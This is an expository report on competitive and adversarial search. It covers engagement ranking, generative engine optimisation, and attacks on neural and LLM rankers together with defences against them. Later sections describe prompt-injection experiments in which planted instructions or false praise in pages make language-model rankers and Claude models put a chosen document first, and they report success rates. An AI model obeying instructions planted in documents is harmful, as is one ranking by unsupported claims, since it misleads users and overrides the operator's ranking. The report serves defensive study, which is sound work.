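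The trained models received only the order of documents, not the ranker's scores. Mordo and colleagues trained them with direct preference optimisation, which made them more likely to write the highest-ranked version of a document than the lowest-ranked one. They produced these pairs of versions in two ways. In the static method, a model rewrote one document per query five times, without competitors. In the dynamic method, five copies of a model competed for 30 rounds on each query.

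In each test contest, all competitors started from the same highly relevant passage and revised it over 30 rounds. The models in the table all received the whole ranked list from the previous two rounds as feedback. The table shows the win rate, which is the share of rounds in which a competitor ranked first, for the trained model and the best prompted competitor. Chance would give a win rate of 0.20.

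| Model and training | Against other models: trained, best prompted | Against untrained copies: trained, best prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, static | 0.29, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.17 |
| Mistral, dynamic | 0.60, 0.11 | 0.75, 0.10 |
| Gemma, dynamic | 0.34, 0.19 | 0.54, 0.15 |
| Llama, dynamic | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.59, 0.14 |
| Qwen, dynamic | 0.33, 0.18 | 0.49, 0.16 |

Every difference is statistically significant except Llama's tie. Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training, so training can matter more than the choice of model. Mordo and colleagues attribute the advantage of dynamic training to the model learning how opponents behave. Some of the advantage may also come from extra examples, because the dynamic method takes a pair from every round while the static method takes one from every query, which seems to give the dynamic method far more data.

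Authors rarely know which ranker a search engine uses, so the researchers also tested Mistral on rankers it had not been trained with. E5 and Contriever are dense rankers, which compare vectors, while BM25 matches words.

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the test | Trained model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, unsupervised | E5, supervised | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| E5, unsupervised | Contriever | 0.28 | 0.25 |
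| E5, unsupervised | BM25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Contriever | E5, supervised | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Contriever | E5, unsupervised | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Contriever | BM25 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Every result was significant except the one for E5 tested on Contriever. A model that trained with Contriever won more than half of all rounds under BM25, a ranker that works quite differently. The model had probably learned something that applies to rankers in general, such as that text close to the query ranks higher, and not just Contriever's peculiarities.

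The trained model won in this test without sacrificing relevance. In the first round, its documents were significantly more relevant than those of its prompted competitors. By round 30 the gap had narrowed, because the competitors improved and all the documents became more similar, much as the students' documents did.

Mordo and colleagues also measured faithfulness, the share of a document's sentences that follow from the original passage. In the first four rounds it stayed above 0.5 for both kinds of model, and in most rounds the trained model was more faithful than the prompted one. But a score just above 0.5 means nearly half the sentences contain something the original doesn't support. Some of these additions may be true and useful, but the measure doesn't separate them from false ones. A seller whose model adds false claims about a product could have a serious problem.

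### A model of quality and clickbait

Authors on a social feed compete for engagement, such as clicks, likes and watch time. They can raise it by making better content or by adding tricks that annoy or mislead people. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study a game in which authors choose how much of each to use. One of their examples uses these formulas:

- engagement = quality + tricks
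- author's cost = quality + γ × tricks
- user's benefit = quality − tricks / t + α

Here γ is the effort needed for a unit of tricks. It is less than 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the user's benefit from content made with no effort. Users accept any item that gives them a benefit of at least zero, and the platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement among those they would accept. An author gains 1 when their item is shown.

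Suppose all users have a tolerance of 1, α is 1 and γ is 0.1. An author who wants more engagement adds tricks first, because they take little effort. Once the user's benefit falls to zero, more tricks would drive the user away unless the author also adds quality. The table shows the minimum quality an author needs for a given amount of tricks.

| Tricks | Least quality needed | Engagement | Author's cost | User's benefit |
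|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.98 | 0 |

Higher-quality content therefore also uses more tricks such as clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds at every equilibrium if users are alike and tricks take effort or money. If users differ in how many tricks they tolerate, it holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across all content.

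Users in this example would be better off with random recommendations than with engagement ranking. If the platform picks at random from acceptable items, authors gain nothing by putting more effort into quality or tricks, so they publish content that took no effort, and the user's benefit is 1. Under engagement ranking, the benefit is never higher than 1 and is often zero. This result depends on effortless content having some value, because if α were zero or less, random recommendations would also give these users no benefit.

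Raising the cost of tricks can lower quality. An author spends at most 1, the value of being shown, on quality and tricks combined. When tricks cost 0.1 per unit, an author can produce up to 0.82 of quality along with 1.82 of tricks. When they cost 0.5 per unit, the limit falls to 0.33 of quality along with 1.33 of tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve quality by being more open about its metric, which would lower the cost of tricks. But the user's benefit is zero at both limits, so the extra quality only compensates for the extra tricks.

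Once authors adapt, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues show this for a case with two authors, tricks that take no effort, and users who differ widely in how much trickery they tolerate. A platform can't simply switch to ranking by quality, though, because it often can't measure quality directly.

### The Twitter audit

Twitter's ranking gives a partial test of the model. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one for 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets at random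 and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feed. All the differences are statistically significant.

| What the users judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
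| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The results for political tweets fit the idea that engagement ranking can serve users worse than a simpler rule. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, yet users said they wanted its political tweets less. They slightly preferred the engagement feed for tweets overall, which counts against the claim that it made them worse off in general.

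An algorithm that amplifies partisan tweets doesn't necessarily amplify extreme ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier randomised experiment by Huszár and colleagues with about 2 million Twitter users. Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

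Immorlica and colleagues used data from Milli's audit to test whether quality and tricks rise together. They measured tricks by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. In the engagement feed, the rank correlation was 0.131 for all tweets, 0.092 for political ones and 0.048 for non-political ones. In the chronological feed, the correlations for the same groups were 0.086, 0.138 and 0.004, and the last was not significant.

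These correlations are weak, and likes are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger makes people like tweets, angry tweets will get more likes even if they are no better than others. The data are consistent with both the model and this simpler explanation.

We can also learn little from the audit about how authors respond, because it compares two selections of tweets that people had already written. If authors have learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm ranks them higher, the chronological feed contains those tweets too, and the audit would understate the algorithm's effect. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, so the figures may not apply to all Twitter users.

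Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets shown to each person by whether that person said they wanted to see similar ones. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform that ranked by what users say they want could therefore lead authors to write less angrily overall while still rewarding attacks on the other side.

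### Writing for AI search

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing content so that AI assistants will cite it or use more of it in their answers. The best-known claim about GEO, from the paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced the term, is that it can raise a page's visibility by up to 40 per cent. Martinez (2026) explains what this figure measures in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies.

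Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query, edited one of the pages, and had the model write an answer with citations. They measured the share of the answer's words attributed to each page, giving less weight to words that came later. Adding quotations raised a page's average share from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2 per cent, while repeating keywords lowered it to 17.7 per cent.

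The edited page was already among the five that the model read, so the test doesn't show that GEO helps an assistant find a page. The five shares add up to 100 per cent, so one page can gain only if others lose. When pages added references, the share of the page in fifth place rose by 115.1 per cent and the share of the page in first place fell by 30.3 per cent.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of edit on about 1,900 queries in six domains, three involving product recommendations and three involving question answering. It measured how many places earlier the assistant cited a document after it was edited. The table shows some of the averages for GPT-4o-mini.

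| Change to one document | Retail | Video games | Books | Web questions | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding statistics | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Adding quotations | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Combining several kinds of edit | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Adding a summary for the model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
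| Moving the document to first place in the prompt | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

Only three of the 54 combinations of edit and domain gave a statistically significant gain: the summary edit in retail and video games, and the combined edit in retail. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the assistant, none did, and every edit lowered the average rank in retail. Both models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

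Puerto and colleagues attribute the contrast with Aggarwal's results to the choice of metric, because an assistant can write more about a page without citing it earlier. They also say Aggarwal's scores generally fell once the measure accounted for position, but this is hard to reconcile with the position-adjusted gains Martinez lists.

They conclude that traditional search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page's place in the search results, works much better than editing for the assistant. Their experiment supports only a narrower claim about how much first place is worth, because they moved the document there themselves and didn't show how an author could do so.

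*E-GEO* (2025), a benchmark of product search, also gives little support to fixed recipes. It matched 13,746 detailed shopping queries with Amazon listings and tested fifteen rules for rewriting a listing. According to Martinez, ten of the fifteen had no effect or made the listing's rank worse, while prompts that the researchers had optimised did better. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) warns that such comparisons can be misleading if one method has more freedom to edit than another. A method that may add new information could beat one that may only reorder sentences, even if it is not a better method.

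An edit can make an assistant more likely to cite a page it retrieves, but less likely to retrieve the page in the first place. Martinez writes the chance of a citation as the product of three chances: that the assistant searches, that it retrieves the page, and that it cites the page once retrieved. If an edit raises the last chance from 20 to 28 per cent, a gain of 40 per cent, but lowers the chance of retrieval from 10 to 7 per cent, the overall chance falls slightly, from 2 to 1.96 per cent, assuming the assistant always searches.

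SAGEO Arena, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues that Martinez describes, found that among 171,003 documents, rewriting only the body text reduced a document's average presence in the first 20 results by about 9 per cent. Presence in the top ten after reranking fell by 16 per cent, and citations in the final answer fell by 6 per cent.

There is even less evidence about actual visitors. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website that had edited some of its pages for AI search. Referrals from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold on the edited pages, but they also rose 3.5-fold on the unedited ones. After allowing for this growth, they estimated that the edits multiplied referrals by 1.82. A placebo test using a different time period gave a p-value of 0.16, so the increase may not have come from the edits. In the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a lasting effect across several platforms on whether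 assistants find a page or what users do next.

The clearest successes in commercial systems come from manipulation, meaning text that tries to influence the model's choice directly. Nestaas and colleagues used it to raise the rate at which an assistant recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent. Pfrommer and colleagues moved a target page up about three places in answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, after giving it the addresses of the pages. Both systems were vulnerable when tested, but the products have since changed.

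### What happens when everyone uses the same method

Puerto and colleagues also took the two most successful edits in retail and video games and varied how many of the ten competing documents used the same edit, from one to all ten. The average gain shrank steadily as more documents adopted the edit and approached zero when all ten did. This is to be expected, because the assistant can cite only one document first.

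Authors may still have to keep editing, because one who stops while the others continue could fall behind. All of them can therefore end up spending effort on edits that leave the order much as it was. Nestaas and colleagues describe the result of black-hat methods as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each author gains by attacking, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody attacked. The hub-gear example has the same structure, although neither author acts dishonestly.

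One author's success with a method is therefore a poor guide to its effects once many authors use it. Martinez recommends testing each method with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of documents using it, and measuring the effect on both authors who use it and those who don't.

### Which edits help readers?

The same edit can help readers on one page and mislead them on another. Adding a statistic is useful if it is true and relevant, but an invented one might be just as likely to attract a citation. Martinez proposes four tests for an acceptable edit:

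1. The facts and qualifications in the document remain true.
2. Readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references.
3. It informs the reader and contains no hidden commands to the model.
4. It discloses any commercial interest and treats competitors fairly.

Reorganising paragraphs or adding a genuine source will usually pass all four tests. A fabricated review fails the second test, and a hidden instruction to recommend a brand fails the third. Fluent writing is not evidence that a change passes or fails.

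Answering the reader's question more directly is probably the safest way to help readers and rank higher. Martinez reports that relevance to the query and position in the prompt are the two factors with the most reliable effect on citations. But when Wan and colleagues gave models conflicting documents, the models strongly favoured text that closely matched the question, often over signs of credibility such as scientific references. More direct answers can therefore help pages with weak evidence as well as those with strong evidence.

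The four tests also allow some edits that leave readers worse off. Repeating keywords can make a page tedious without making it false. Replacing the only paragraph about a rare hub gear also passes every test, since the rest of the page is still accurate and hides nothing. The definition of white-hat in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* would exclude this edit because it harms search as a whole, but an operator looking only at the finished page couldn't tell that anything was missing.

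## How easily can altered text fool a neural ranker, and which defences help?

Altered text often fools neural rankers. In one study, a single added sentence moved 44.5 per cent of the chosen passages from below 50th place into the top ten. In another, instructions planted in a document made several large language models choose it in more than nine trials out of ten. Operators can filter out altered pages, train rankers on examples of them, or choose a model that resists them, but each defence works against some kinds of altered text and does little against others.

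### Cues without substance

A neural ranker learns which features of a text were associated with relevance in its training examples. Passages that explain how to file a tax return usually mention forms, income and deductions, so the ranker learns to favour such words for queries about tax returns. It doesn't check separately whether the passage answers the question. This rarely matters for ordinary pages, where the words and the answer usually occur together, so NDCG on ordinary test data stays high. But an author can include the words without answering the question. Researchers call a document altered to exploit a ranker in this way an adversarial document.

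*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the query "learn how to fill out income tax return". One passage, about how US tax rules treat the salary of someone employed by a congregation, ranked 72nd. It rose to 4th after a language model added one sentence. The researchers had trained that model on sentences that neither repeated the query nor answered it directly, so the ranker was probably responding to the added sentence's topic rather than to a better answer.

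Authors can alter text in other ways too. Some search for words that happen to influence one particular model, whether or not they make sense to a reader. Others write instructions telling a language-model ranker what to choose. These methods require different knowledge of the ranker and leave different traces for a filter to find.

### Added text that sounds relevant

Bigdeli and colleagues assumed that the attacker could submit queries and see the order of the results, but not the scores or the ranker's internals. Their main target was a cross-encoder, a network that reads the query and passage together. They tested it on 200 queries from MS MARCO, a public collection of 8.8 million web passages. For each query, they altered five passages ranked between 51st and 100th, and the five at the bottom of a list of 1,000. The added text averaged about 20 tokens.

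The table gives the percentage of altered passages that reached the top 10 and the top 50. The attacking model was trained only against the main cross-encoder.

| Ranker | From places 51–100: top 10 | From places 51–100: top 50 | From the bottom five: top 10 | From the bottom five: top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cross-encoder | 44.5 | 95.8 | 22.2 | 70.5 |
| DistilRoBERTa (cross-encoder) | 43.1 | 89.6 | 23.5 | 59.9 |
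| ELECTRA (cross-encoder) | 43.1 | 92.1 | 17.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (compares vectors) | 27.6 | 84.6 | 4.6 | 31.4 |
| RankZephyr (language model) | 19.0 | 62.2 | 5.6 | 25.5 |

The two other cross-encoders were almost as easy to fool as the main one, which suggests that all three had learned similar cues. The language model was harder to fool but far from safe. The researchers chose passages by their places in the main ranker's list, so some may already have been in the other rankers' top 50. The top-50 figures for those rankers probably exaggerate the effect somewhat.

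The main ranker may be more vulnerable than its row suggests. Bigdeli and colleagues tried 1,000 queries when preparing their training data and found no sufficiently strong example for 125 of them. They put all 125 in the test set of 200, so difficult queries are heavily overrepresented there. On queries from a 2019 research competition, 79.5 per cent of the passages from places 51 to 100 reached the top ten, as did 56.9 per cent of those from the bottom five.

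The attacker had more help than the paper's summary implies. The summary describes the trained model as needing no further access to the ranker, but in the test the ranker scored several versions of each passage and the attacker kept the best one. An author who could publish only one version would probably do worse.

Automatic checks detected few problems in the altered passages. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, was 42.5, compared with 45.1 for the originals. Lower values mean more fluent text, so a perplexity filter would be unlikely to single them out. A spam filter flagged about as many altered passages as originals. An older method that inserts strings of trigger words raised perplexity to 135.3, and only 4 per cent of its passages passed a check for acceptable language. None of these checks measures whether a human reader would notice an out-of-place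 sentence.

### Text tuned against a model

An attacker with access to a model's internal values can calculate how each possible word would change the model's output and choose words accordingly. This is possible with open models, but not directly with a commercial ranker that returns only its results.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, tested such a method on four open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, DeepSeek and Vicuna. Each model ranked books, cameras or coffee machines from short descriptions, and the method added 30 tokens to one of the descriptions. A product's average place would be 5.5 without the added text. With it, the average ranged from 2.36 to 5.33, depending on the model and the type of product, with a mean of about 3.7 across all twelve combinations.

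Xing and colleagues also tested two older methods. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had reported strong effects that evaded detection, but in this test its method gave the target product an average rank of about 5.7, no better than leaving the description alone. The other method averaged 6.2. Earlier tests had always put the target product last in the prompt, while Xing and colleagues shuffled the products, so the older methods may have worked only with the target in a fixed position. However, Xing and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better.

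The newer method's text was also more fluent, with perplexities of 11 to 29 against 40 to 96 for StealthRank. But these scores cover the added text and the original description together, so ordinary sentences could partly hide an odd one. The newer method had no clear advantage on a separate measure of suspicious words, so a filter that looks for such words might catch its text about as often as text from the older methods.

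### Instructions to a language-model ranker

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a document for the language model that ranks it. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of instruction. One gives the model a new task, choosing the document that contains the instruction. The other changes the criteria for relevance to ones this document meets. The wording is fixed in advance, so the document's author needs no access to the ranker.

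Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated these experiments and extended them to more models. They compared three ways of prompting a ranker, whose names here describe how the model compares documents and not how it was trained:

- In pairwise ranking, the model reads two documents and chooses the better one.
- In setwise ranking, it reads a small set and chooses the best one.
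- In listwise ranking, it reads a list and writes out the whole order.

Each set or list contained four documents. The researchers had the model rank the unaltered documents, then inserted an instruction into one that it had not ranked first. They counted a success if the model then ranked that document first. The table gives the percentage of successes among valid answers for web-search queries, with the instruction at the end of the document.

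| Model | New task, pairwise | New task, setwise | New criteria, pairwise | New criteria, setwise | New criteria, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 100 | 73 | 3 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 96 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 61 | 56 | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 99 | 95 | 71 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
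| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Flan-T5-XL, 3 billion | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | no valid answers |

The table omits the new-task instruction in listwise ranking because it is hard to compare with the other columns after Yin and colleagues had to correct an error in its original wording. The replication otherwise agreed well with the original. In pairwise and setwise ranking, average success rates differed by less than 6 percentage points.

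The larger models were vulnerable under every prompting method, although listwise ranking seemed to protect some of the smaller ones. In the Gemma family, larger models were almost always more vulnerable. The pattern was less regular for Qwen3, whose smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the new criteria in 75 per cent of pairwise trials. Larger models may be more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, which also helps make them useful as rankers.

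Yin and colleagues then measured the damage to a complete ranking. BM25 fetched candidates for each query, and a language model reranked the top 100 by setwise comparisons. The researchers planted instructions in every candidate that human judges had labelled irrelevant. Llama 3.3's NDCG@10 fell from 0.729 to an average of 0.144, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.746 to 0.193. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so reranking with either model gave much worse results than not reranking at all.

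In the replication, moving the instruction within the document also changed NDCG@10 by 0.11 on average, although Qian and colleagues had suggested that placement made little difference. A test that uses only one placement can therefore understate the risk.

### Why Flan-T5 resisted

The planted instructions barely affected the Flan-T5 models. Flan-T5-XL had an NDCG@10 of 0.695 on clean documents and averaged 0.699 with the instructions added. Flan-T5-Large, with 0.8 billion parameters, was equally resistant.

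These models have an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The other models in the table have only a decoder, which reads from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that the encoder relates each part of the prompt to the whole and gives less weight to whatever comes last. They also point out that Flan-T5 learned by filling in missing stretches of text, which may have taught it to recognise text that doesn't fit its surroundings.

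The study did not test either explanation. The Flan-T5 models are also older and were trained differently, so their network design may not be the only cause. They may be worse at following unexpected instructions. A convincing test would compare models with the same training data but different designs, and would use instructions developed specifically against Flan-T5, because the ones in this study came from work on other models.

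Two other low success rates reflect failure at the ranking task, not resistance to attack. Flan-T5 never wrote a valid list in listwise ranking, even with clean documents, so the attack success rate was 0 per cent. The rate for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters averaged 8 per cent, but the model ranked clean documents too poorly for an attack to do further harm, with an NDCG@10 of only 0.233. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size.

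The full-ranking test is also unrealistically severe, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. A seller can't usually edit every irrelevant page that a search engine retrieves. Suppose ten equally relevant pages fill the top ten, and a seller edits one irrelevant page so that it jumps to first place and pushes out the tenth page. NDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78, a much smaller drop than Llama's. The seller still gets first place, so an attack can succeed completely while NDCG falls only modestly.

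### Claims that a model repeats

Page authors can sometimes manipulate a ranking without giving the model instructions. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on requests for the best restaurants, hotels or wildlife tours in a city. They saved the web pages each model had found, edited one, and gave the set back to the model in the same order. An automated attacker could see the model's answer after each edit and had up to 20 attempts to move a chosen business to first place.

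The attack succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. Without edits, the chosen business never came first in 160 repetitions. When the researchers retried the 62 successful edits in new sessions, the business came first 94 per cent of the time with Haiku and 58 per cent with Sonnet. The overall success rate of 50 per cent somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness, because 32 of the trials used only methods that had done well earlier. In the four complete rounds of testing, the rate was 43 per cent.

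Plain claims in the visible text, such as a statement that a business ranks first, succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions there succeeded in only 2 of 12. Claims in a page's metadata, which ordinary visitors don't see, succeeded in 9 of 16. These models seem to have learned to discount instructions from a web page more than unsupported praise. Praise is harder to discount because honest guide writers also say which hotel they consider best, and a model has to rely on some guides to answer at all.

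The 124 trials used only eight combinations of query and model, so the percentages may not hold for other subjects. Because the researchers fixed the set of pages, they didn't test whether a live search would still find the edited page.

### Getting through a complete search system

An altered page must still be retrieved before a reranker or an AI assistant can process it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven published attacks on Amazon product listings in a three-stage system. BM25 or a vector search fetched ten products, Qwen3-8B reranked them, and the same model recommended three of the top five.

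The researchers altered the product that had ranked tenth after reranking, then ran the whole search again. The table gives the percentage of altered products that the first stage still retrieved.

| Kind of altered text | BM25 | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions (one method) | 50.5 | 68.0 |
| Text that a language model refined by trial and error (average of three) | 90.0 | 93.5 |
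| Text tuned with the model's internal values (average of three) | 72.8 | 77.0 |

Fixed instructions were among the strongest attacks when the researchers gave the altered product directly to the reranker. In the complete system, these instructions often kept the product from reaching the reranker, because the extra text made the listing less similar to the query. Tuned text, including text produced by the methods of Xing and colleagues and of StealthRank, succeeded in less than 2 per cent of cases, even though the researchers had tuned it against the same model that did the reranking.

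Text that a language model refined by trial and error remained effective. An attacker can produce it using only the ranker's responses, without access to its internal values, and the text tends to stay on topic. This is the most worrying result for an operator, because the attack is realistic and the first stage removes only a small share of such text.

The reranker sometimes helped the attacks. In tests with a fixed list of ten products, adding it raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because it moved altered products up the list before the final model read them. Passing on only the top five products reduced that increase by 4.6 points. An extra stage therefore protects a system only if the altered text doesn't fool that stage.

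Retrieval probably looks like a better filter here than it usually is, because this system reranks only ten candidates. It loses an altered listing that drops from 8th to 15th place, but a system that reranks 100 candidates would keep it. The attackers also did not design their text to survive retrieval, and attackers who did might lose fewer products. Tests on live services are rare, and their results soon go out of date.

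### Filters and trained detectors

A perplexity filter can remove clumsy text, such as strings of trigger words, but it does little against added sentences that sound relevant, because those by Bigdeli and colleagues were slightly more fluent than the passages around them. Detectors trained on examples can learn other signs of manipulation. In the three-stage system of Yin and colleagues, no ready-made defence worked against all the attacks, but a small detector they had trained further on a set of attacks reached an F1 score of 97.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

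An operator can't tell from that score how many honest pages the detector would remove. Suppose a detector catches 97.3 per cent of altered listings and wrongly flags 2.7 per cent of honest ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 97.3 per cent. In a catalogue of a million listings, with 1,000 altered, it would catch 973 of the altered listings but also flag about 27,000 honest ones. Removing every flagged listing would lower NDCG on clean queries whenever a good product was among them. It would be safer to send flagged listings to a person or a second check.

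An author who learns which listings a detector removes can also keep rewriting until a version passes. In experiments by Caville and colleagues, repeated attempts helped the attacker even without a detector. The attacker succeeded in 12 trials at the first attempt and in 62 by the twentieth. With Sonnet, in the complete rounds of testing, it succeeded in none of 46 trials at first and in 12 by the end. A defence that stops a fixed collection of altered pages may therefore do much less against an author who can see the results and try again.

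### Adversarial training

Engineers can also use adversarial training, which adds altered documents to a ranker's training data and labels them by their real relevance. If many passages contain the right words but no answer, training pushes the ranker to use better signals of relevance than the words. This method suits both text that sounds relevant and text tuned against a model. For a language-model ranker, the training data could include documents with planted instructions.

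*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the gains from adversarial training and detection as modest. A ranker trained on one kind of change often remains vulnerable to another. Defences against misspellings, for example, typically fail against synonyms, and vice versa. The paper argues for a different defence, but its objection is reasonable because engineers can train only on attacks they have thought of or seen.

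An attacker could in principle also retrain against the improved ranker, because the method of Bigdeli and colleagues learns from a ranker's results. How much NDCG falls after training on altered text depends on the examples. If most training passages in a certain style are altered, the ranker may learn to rank unaltered passages in that style lower too. An operator should therefore measure NDCG on clean queries before and after the training, and test the ranker on kinds of altered text that the training left out.

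### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can move a document into the top places. It holds against any author who stays within that limit, even one who knows how the defence works.

*RobustMask* gets its guarantee by hiding words at random. It makes many copies of a passage, each with different words hidden, and has the ranker compare every copy with a competing passage. A majority vote across these comparisons decides the order. If an author has changed only a few words, many of the copies won't contain any of the changed words.

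In a simplified example, a passage has 100 words and each copy shows 20 of them. The author changes two words. About 64 per cent of the copies contain neither changed word, so the change can affect at most 36 per cent of the votes. If 95 per cent of the votes originally put the passage below a better one, at least 59 per cent still do, and the order can't change. With five changed words, about 68 per cent of the copies contain at least one, and the guarantee fails. Showing only five words per copy would restore the guarantee, but the ranker would make more mistakes on unaltered passages.

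Liu and colleagues report that they could certify more than 20 per cent of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30 per cent of their words. Their defence cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 57.4 to 16.7 per cent. On clean MS MARCO data, it lowered NDCG@10 by 1 to 2 per cent, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for CertDR, an earlier certified method. CertDR also assumes that the defender knows which synonyms an attacker may use.

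Most of the top ten passages had no certificate at the 30 per cent limit, although a passage without one isn't necessarily easy to attack. The guarantee is defined by the number of words replaced in a passage of fixed length, so it doesn't directly cover an added sentence, and an author who rewrites a whole page exceeds any such limit. The method also takes more computing time because the ranker has to process many copies of each passage. Certification seems better suited to small changes in wording than to the added text that Bigdeli and colleagues studied.

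### Separating documents from instructions

Operators can mark retrieved documents as data and train a language model to ignore instructions in them. Caville and colleagues' experiments on Claude give some indirect evidence for this approach. They supplied pages in a format that identifies them as search results, and instructions in the visible text rarely worked. However, they didn't test the same pages as ordinary text, so the format may not be why the instructions rarely worked.

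Marking the documents also can't stop a false claim that a hotel is the best in the city, because the claim is ordinary content that the model is supposed to read. A ranker could give less weight to praise from an author with an interest in the outcome, but this requires information about who wrote the page.

Operators could also choose a model that resists inserted instructions, such as Flan-T5-XL. On clean documents, its NDCG@10 was 0.051 lower than Qwen3-14B's, the best in the replication by Yin and colleagues, but 0.022 higher than that of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, so a resistant model isn't always less accurate than others of similar size. An operator would have to decide whether the protection justified the loss of accuracy relative to the best model, without knowing how well Flan-T5 would resist instructions written for it.

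### Combining unlike rankers

An altered page that fools one ranker may not fool another. Suppose the alteration moves a page from 70th to 4th place in one ranker, but only to 40th in a second. If the system sorts pages by their average place across the two rankers, this page averages 22 and probably stays out of the top ten.

Bigdeli and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the benefit of requiring two rankers to agree. Of the passages from places 51 to 100, 44.5 per cent reached the main cross-encoder's top ten and 19.0 per cent reached RankZephyr's. A system that accepted only passages in both top tens would let through at most 19.0 per cent, or about 8.5 per cent if the two rankers' mistakes were unrelated. The true figure is probably between the two, because a sentence that raises a passage's score with one ranker often raises it with another. The rule would also remove good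 passages that only one ranker placed in its top ten, so it could lower NDCG on clean data.

Combining rankers should help most against text tuned to one model's quirks and against planted instructions, which word-matching and vector rankers don't follow. It should help least against fluent, on-topic text. For example, the language model that Mordo and colleagues trained against one ranker also won most rounds under another. An author who can see the combined results can train against those as well.

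## How can an operator tell whether a higher score means better results?

An operator can compare the score with evidence that wasn't used to train the ranker. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* that a test on old logs takes one or two hours at Airbnb, while a live test takes weeks. They add that NDCG and the booking rate, the metric Airbnb cares about most, often give conflicting results.

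### Fresh human grades

A rise in NDCG on logged clicks may only mean that the new ranker copies the old display order more closely. The operator can check for this with human grades that nobody used to train the ranker or choose its settings. The operator takes a random sample of recent queries and asks people to grade the top ten results from both rankers, without telling them which ranker supplied which result. At the 48 cents a label quoted earlier, grading 500 queries would cost $4,800, or less where the two lists overlap.

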